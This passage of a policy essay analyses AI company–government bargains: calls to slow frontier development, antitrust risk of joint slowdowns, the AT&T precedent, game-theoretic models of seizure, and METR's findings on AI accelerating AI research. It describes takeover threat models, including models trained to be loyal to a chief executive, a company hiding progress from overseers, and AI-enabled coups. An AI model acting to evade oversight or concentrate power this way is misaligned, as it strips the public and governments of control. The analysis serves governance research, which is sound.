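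The most detailed proposal came on 12 September from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for acting now because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had involved a swarm of agents running on OpenAI's models. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time for safety research. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access, common limits for companies in democratic countries and, if possible, agreements with authoritarian governments.

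Altman and Musk agreed the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Huang and Zuckerberg played down the danger of runaway AI and emphasized that each company is responsible for its own products.

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to one that does not, so each may want a slowdown only if the others join. A government could help by setting the same limit for all of them and checking compliance. This is the best argument that cooperation with the state can make the race safer. Companies can still act alone. AP reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in late September because of safety concerns, and that Altman said the company's pacing sometimes meant not training a model at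 all.

Critics suspected that the leaders wanted to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies request both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, also objected to letting a small group of companies write the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver.

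How a slowdown affects competition depends more on its design than on its supporters' motives. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would give smaller companies time to catch up, whereas a license that every developer needed would make catching up harder, because the leaders can spread its cost over far more revenue.

Trump rejected the idea in mid-September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On the day of the Accord, he said there would be no second place in the race with China. The two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he saw no reason to cooperate much further while the United States was ahead.

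### National champions

A national champion is a company that a government favors because it expects the company to beat foreign competitors. A champion with no serious competitor at home could take more time over safety, as a joint project could. But the government probably chose the champion to win, so it may push the company to go faster. It may also be reluctant to enforce a safety rule against its only contender.

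The size of a country's lead affects how long it can slow down by itself. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept advancing at the Americans' old speed, the Chinese would gain one day for every two that passed and close a 93-day gap in about six months. Amodei wanted to gain a year or two. The Americans may have longer than six months, because their private models could be further ahead and because some Chinese progress may depend on distillation (training a model on another model's answers), in which case Chinese progress would slow too. Amodei wants to protect the lead through chip restrictions and measures against unauthorized distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

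Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also considers how short the lead is but draws a different conclusion. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so Abiri argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules permanently for a temporary advantage. This is a strong objection to the hope that a champion could win for good and then make its models safe. It is a weaker objection to the worry that a country that slowed down alone would fall behind, because a short lead is easy to lose.

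So far, rivalry with China has influenced the US government more than the companies' calls for a slowdown have. But officials have reportedly delayed or pulled back several models, so cooperation seems able to hold back particular releases even when the government refuses to slow development as a whole.

### What happened with AT&T

The United States has tried a long-term bargain with a dominant technology company before. By 1913 the telephone company AT&T had bought many of its competitors and controlled the telegraph company Western Union, and the Justice Department was pursuing it under antitrust law. In a letter offering to settle, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury promised that the company would sell its stake in Western Union, let independent telephone companies connect to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors without regulators' approval.

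The promise helped the independents connect, but they did not stay independent for long. In 1921 Congress let regulators exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law, and AT&T eventually owned about four-fifths of the country's telephones. Regulators supervised its prices and shielded it from most competition. In 1955 they even upheld its ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that customers attached to the telephone to keep people nearby from hearing them. A court overruled the regulators the next year.

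AT&T's work for the military won it the Defense Department's support against an antitrust suit. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent the attorney general a memorandum urging him not to split them up. A congressional investigation later revealed that AT&T's managers had drafted it. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric but largely confined AT&T to the regulated telephone business. It also required AT&T to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents without charging royalties.

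The economist Martin Watzinger and his colleagues later found that the free patents led to a lasting increase in innovation, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still keep competitors' equipment off its network. Open-weight models may have a similar limitation. A start-up can build on a downloaded model, but this won't win it federal customers if agencies have tied their systems to another supplier.

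The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted the department to drop the case in 1981, but it went ahead, and AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. The breakup took effect on 1 January 1984. Long-distance prices then fell as competitors won customers, although changes in regulated charges caused part of the fall.

The government was therefore able to undo its bargain with AT&T, but doing so took 71 years, and the Defense Department resisted twice. A government that depends on one AI company for its defense should expect similar resistance from its own officials. The case offers little evidence about the race between countries, because AT&T had no foreign competitor.

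### Rules that would limit the harm

Agencies could put large AI contracts out to open bidding and publish their reasons when they don't. They could also publish the criteria for trusted partner lists and let excluded companies appeal. These steps would add some delay, so an agency dealing with an emergency might need a temporary exemption.

Agencies could also buy from several suppliers. This would do less to weaken limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons if Congress had written those limits into law.

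A second supplier is of little use to an agency that cannot move its work. Garland explains that documents and chats transfer fairly easily between AI platforms, while fine-tuned models (models with extra training for a particular task) and custom agents do not. The $1 deals generally left out the programming interfaces agencies would need to build systems that work with more than one model. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, filed protests arguing that the deals would lock agencies in. The GAO dismissed the protests for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on that argument.

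No one has yet worked out how to make a fine-tuned model fully portable, so a contract cannot just require full portability. Agencies could still insist on programming interfaces, and keep their own training examples and tests so that they can adapt another model later. They may need stronger contracts for this, since the GAO reports that agencies have long had trouble getting the necessary data rights.

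Antitrust permission for safety work is harder to design. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output. If restricting output were the slowdown's only purpose, it would be automatically illegal, and a safety justification would probably not change that. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, a court would weigh its benefits against its harms. Customers have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

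Lawyers disagree about how far companies may cooperate under existing law. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output and are lawful. Others warn that companies may treat a common safety standard as a maximum. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recounts that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The Accord's signatories, who have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, could run into the same problem.

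The table gives a rough judgement of the legal risk.

| Agreement between competitors | Possible benefit | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share technical details of attacks and software flaws | Everyone can fix them sooner | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and plans |
| Use the same safety tests | Outsiders can compare results | Low to moderate; higher if they agree not to exceed the standard |
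| Release no model until it passes an agreed test | Less pressure to cut corners | Moderate |
| Cap the size or speed of training | More time for safety research | High |
| Refuse to sell for a particular use | More leverage over the buyer | High |

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought the companies needed none to talk about safety. Current and former antitrust officials are mostly skeptical of an exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. They point to a 2014 government statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. That approach would cover the first row of the table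 and perhaps the second, but it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the timing of releases or the pace of development.

For those questions, companies can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The department could require that its lawyers attend meetings, that smaller developers can take part, and that every company remains free to exceed the common standard. If the companies want an agreed cap on training, it would be safer for Congress to set it, because they would then be obeying a law instead of an agreement with competitors. The law could expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it.

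## Would a bargain survive a rapid rise in one side's power?

A bargain can collapse before anyone's power has changed. The side that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight now, while it can still win, because it cannot trust the other side to keep its promises once it is stronger. Powell found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. It can lead to war even if neither side hides information or misjudges how power will shift.

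### Fighting before the balance shifts

Suppose control of an AI system is worth 100 in each of two periods. If the state fights now, perhaps by seizing the company, it has a 0.8 chance of winning and keeping control for both periods. The state loses 20 in the fight whoever wins, so it expects 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140. The company loses 10, so it expects 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Together they expect 170, so a fight wastes 30 of the 200.

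By the next period, the company's new models will have cut the state's chance of winning to 0.2. The company will then expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a fight over that period, so it can insist on 70 and leave the state 30. Even if the company gives up the entire 100 today, the state gets at most 100 + 30 = 130 from peace, which is less than the 140 it expects from fighting, so it fights.

A binding promise by the company to give the state 50 next period would restore a deal. The state could then accept as little as 90 now, and the company would get 10 now and 50 later, twice what it expects from a fight. But the company could get 70 next period by breaking the promise, so it would keep it only if breaking it made the company lose more than 20.

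Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus. Here the amount the company can secure by fighting rises from 30 to 70, a shift of 40, which exceeds the surplus of 30. If the state's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, the company could insist on 50 next period instead of 70. The shift would then be only 20, and the two could agree without any promise.

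The state is also less likely to fight if it doubts that the shift is coming. If its chance stayed at 0.8, the company could insist on only 10 next period, and peace would be worth up to 190 to the state. The state should therefore fight only if it is more than about 83% sure that the shift is coming. If a seizure cost it 5 instead of 20, that threshold would fall to about 58%.

A government could therefore move against an AI company that has done nothing wrong, only because it believes a forecast that the company will become much more powerful. Whether it should believe that forecast depends on how much power an AI company could gain.

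### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in Planned Obsolescence that the leading AI company could gain power that no institution can match. Her argument has five steps:

1. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Developers already need it to find and fix software flaws fast enough, and auditors and police may later need it against automated fraud and armed drones.
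2. Every country's military eventually comes to depend on AI for defense against other militaries' AI.
3. The leading companies are now only a few months apart, so customers can switch between them fairly easily.
4. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months becomes a much larger gap in ability. The leader's systems could then overwhelm every defense that relies on its competitors' systems.
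5. The government must then rely on the leader for protection against the leader. If the company has trained its models to be loyal to its chief executive, the government is in effect staffed by double agents. The company could also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons.

Cotra prefers two remedies to keeping several companies level with one another, which would be hard to engineer and would tighten the race, leaving each company less time for safety. Companies would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly retraining the models. A third party would have to verify both.

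The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. If research speeds up only modestly, or if competitors speed up as much as the leader and can still defend against it, customers and governments keep their alternatives.

### Would governments step in first?

The main reply is that governments start with far more hard power than companies. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. It judges a private company the least likely kind of project to do so, because the company's own government can monitor it and take control by force once the danger becomes clear.

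Officials could start with informal requests rather than force. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading company and asking, unofficially, to follow its progress. They could keep export laws in reserve as a threat, and legislators could pass new laws in a crisis. The essay concedes that a company might escape government control if AI improved fast enough. In *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State*, testdrivenzen similarly complains that many forecasts treat governments as mere background to competition between companies.

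Events in 2026 support this reply. The US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market overnight, and government testers see many models before release. A company that planned to overpower the state would have to hide its progress from officials who already watch it closely.

But hard power helps only if the government uses it in time. If the army's drones, networks and intelligence analysis all run on one company's models, the government may no longer be able to act against that company. Cotra and her critics therefore disagree largely about whether officials will recognize the danger before they depend on the company.

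The reply is also less reassuring than it sounds, because early intervention makes a seizure more likely even as it reduces the chance of company dominance. A government that intervenes first because it expects to be weaker later is acting like the state in the two-period example. Forethought expects such an intervention to produce a government project set up in haste and without other countries' involvement.

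### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

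METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Lorica adds that the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, though it is not confident that it would have noticed one.

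Employees using the strongest internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even if they exaggerated, the gap between that figure and a doubling of overall progress suggests that large gains for individual researchers lead to much smaller gains for the company. People still direct the research, and AI mostly assists them.

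METR studied only Anthropic and did not measure its lead over competitors or governments, so the findings cannot show whether everyone sped up equally or only Anthropic did. If everyone did, a lead of 93 days would still be 93 days, but it would contain as much progress as 186 days did before, which is the effect Cotra describes on a small scale. If only Anthropic did, the lead would grow in days as well. Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of power over a state, since a company would need factories, weapons and people willing to use them.

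The findings imply that governments have less time to act than they might expect. In the year it takes to pass a law, AI would make two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Officials who judge progress by released products will also be behind, because much of the evidence for the acceleration comes from models that Anthropic had not released.

A company and a government may also disagree about when to act. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government that planned to intervene at some threshold could have the same disagreement with a company and lose months trying to resolve it.

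### Losing the ability to restrain AI

A government can keep its power over every AI company and still lose the ability to stop dangerous AI. *The Closing Window* examines how this could happen, starting from a plan in which governments ban training runs above a certain size and monitor the data centers capable of them.

Such a ban works only while dangerous models need large clusters of chips. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to the estimates the paper cites. If training took equally long, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 after two years at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast rate, which would be much harder for inspectors to find.

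A finished model is even harder to control. It may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. No one knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. If someone publishes or steals the weights, a government might not get the model back even if it arrested the company's whole board.

Political obstacles may arise first. Once hospitals, businesses and armies rely on AI, restraint means giving up more, and the companies will have money to lobby against it. The paper classifies company influence as reversible but the spread of better algorithms as almost impossible to undo.

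The paper's evidence that time to act is running out is stronger than its evidence about when it will run out. Most AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in a fairly small number of large data centers, and a few factories make nearly all the new ones. The paper says there are no clear points of no return and therefore recommends acting early. Early monitoring imposes little burden, but the same reasoning could lead a frightened government to seize a company long before it needed to.

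### When the state no longer needs the company

The shift could also favor the state. A company's best protection against seizure is that its researchers could leave, and it would lose that protection if AI could do their work.

Reversing the roles in the two-period example gives the company a reason to fight. If it had a 0.8 chance of winning now, it would expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 from fighting. If that chance fell to 0.2 next period, the state could insist on 60 of that period's 100, so peace would be worth at most 100 + 40 = 140 to the company. The company would therefore do better to fight now, perhaps by cutting off service or moving staff and models abroad.

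No company has a 0.8 chance of winning against its home government. A weaker company would more likely try to avoid the shift in power, for example by refusing to hand over its model weights or by seeking legal protection while officials still need its help. Some secrecy that looks like arrogance may be this kind of self-defense. For now, Anthropic's staff remain hard to replace. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

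The public has as much reason to worry about this shift as the company does. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that exclusive access to advanced AI would help a small group plan strategy, produce propaganda and find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. A president could use that help as easily as a chief executive could. Such a group might need to control only part of the armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

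### Four long-run outcomes

The outcome depends on how fast power shifts, who notices, and whether the winner still needs anyone else. The table gives four possibilities. Interpreting the early signs takes judgement, and several could have innocent explanations.

| Outcome | Conditions | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Continued mutual dependence | AI advances steadily; several companies stay close together; neither side can replace the other | Companies sometimes refuse the government and survive; agencies can change supplier; both sides obey court rulings |
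| Absorption | Officials see the shift coming; the state can run and improve models without the company's willing help | Voluntary reviews become compulsory in practice; officials direct research; the state holds copies of the weights |
| Company dominance | Research speeds up sharply at one company; the government notices late or already depends on its models | Internal models pull far ahead of public ones; competitors fall behind; officials lose sight of internal work |
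| A joint regime that outsiders cannot remove | Company leaders and officeholders need each other but few other people; they alone control the best models | Models trained to obey particular officials; secret terms; joint efforts to weaken courts, elections or competitors |

The United States is closest to mutual dependence. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and kept growing, and the Pentagon found other suppliers. There are also some signs of absorption, such as reported pressure to join voluntary reviews, but officials do not run the companies' research.

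Company dominance requires the most things to go wrong at once. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, described a scenario for 80,000 Hours in which the executives of a single AI company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world. This would require an intelligence explosion at one company, in which AI improves itself very rapidly. The small gaps between today's leading companies make this less likely, but a sharp acceleration could widen them quickly.

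A joint regime could develop from either absorption or mutual dependence. Voters, courts and competitors could no longer end it, as they could the joint projects discussed earlier. Leaders who depended less on citizens' work and taxes could use the company's models to stay in power, and the company could rely on those leaders for protection from competitors and prosecutors. In the repeated game, this might be the most durable bargain, because each partner would lose everything by betraying the other.

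### What could bind future power

Penalties that look large today may not restrain a company or state that expects to become vastly richer. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They suggest looking for "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that make it difficult or impossible to break a promise later.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, reaches a more hopeful result. In his model, shifts in power never cause war if the two sides can bargain over the sources of power themselves. The company in the two-period example could give up enough of its future advantage that the state's chance fell only to 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the state would then have no reason to fight. Countries have made such deals. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited five navies and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

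**Shared access to models.** Cotra's proposal to make companies sell their internal models would reduce the leader's advantage, but it could also spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because of that risk. A narrower rule could give early access to the government, competing developers and independent evaluators. Congress and the courts should have access too, because giving it only to the executive would make absorption or a joint regime more likely. Equal access would still not mean equal power. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that companies can devote about 10,000 times as much computing power to their own AI as ordinary users have.

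**Dispersed control of computing power.** *The Closing Window* recommends keeping chips in a few large data centers, where inspectors can find them. Control can still be divided if the largest training runs need approval from more than one authority. The European Coal and Steel Community did something similar in 1951, when France and Germany put two industries essential to war under a common High Authority. The Authority could not force a member to comply, but its monitoring would give early warning of cheating.

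Chadefaux's result does not hold when the sources of power are also sources of income. A state could give up battleships without losing income, but an AI company that gave up chips would lose revenue. Neither side can hand back knowledge, and one breakthrough may matter more than any number of chips.

METR's work at Anthropic shows both the reach and the limits of outside verification when a company cooperates. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show others how to go faster. That concern is a good reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, but a weak one for withholding it from Congress. Evaluators could present the evidence to a congressional committee in secret session, so that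 officials would not have to choose between trusting the company and seizing it.

The Accord may not help much with this, because its list of areas to monitor, as Business Standard describes it, does not include how fast AI is speeding up research.

Both sides may accept limits more easily before they know who will gain. Suppose one side will become dominant next period and take 90 of the 100 units at stake. If each thinks it has an even chance of being that side, each expects 50 on average. A rule that limits the winner to 60 also gives each an average of 50, with much less risk, so two cautious sides would both sign it. Once the winner is known, that side would lose 30 by signing.

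A company and a government could, for example, agree now that neither will use a model above some level of ability without telling an outside evaluator. They would not need to agree on which of them is likely to end up more powerful.

The limits would probably need revision, because nobody knows enough about advanced AI to write permanent rules. Forethought recommends that a government-led AGI project have explicitly interim governance with a date for renegotiation, as Intelsat did. If the arrangement lapses after one side has become dominant, that side can write the next one alone. The old limits should therefore stay in force until both sides agree to replace them.
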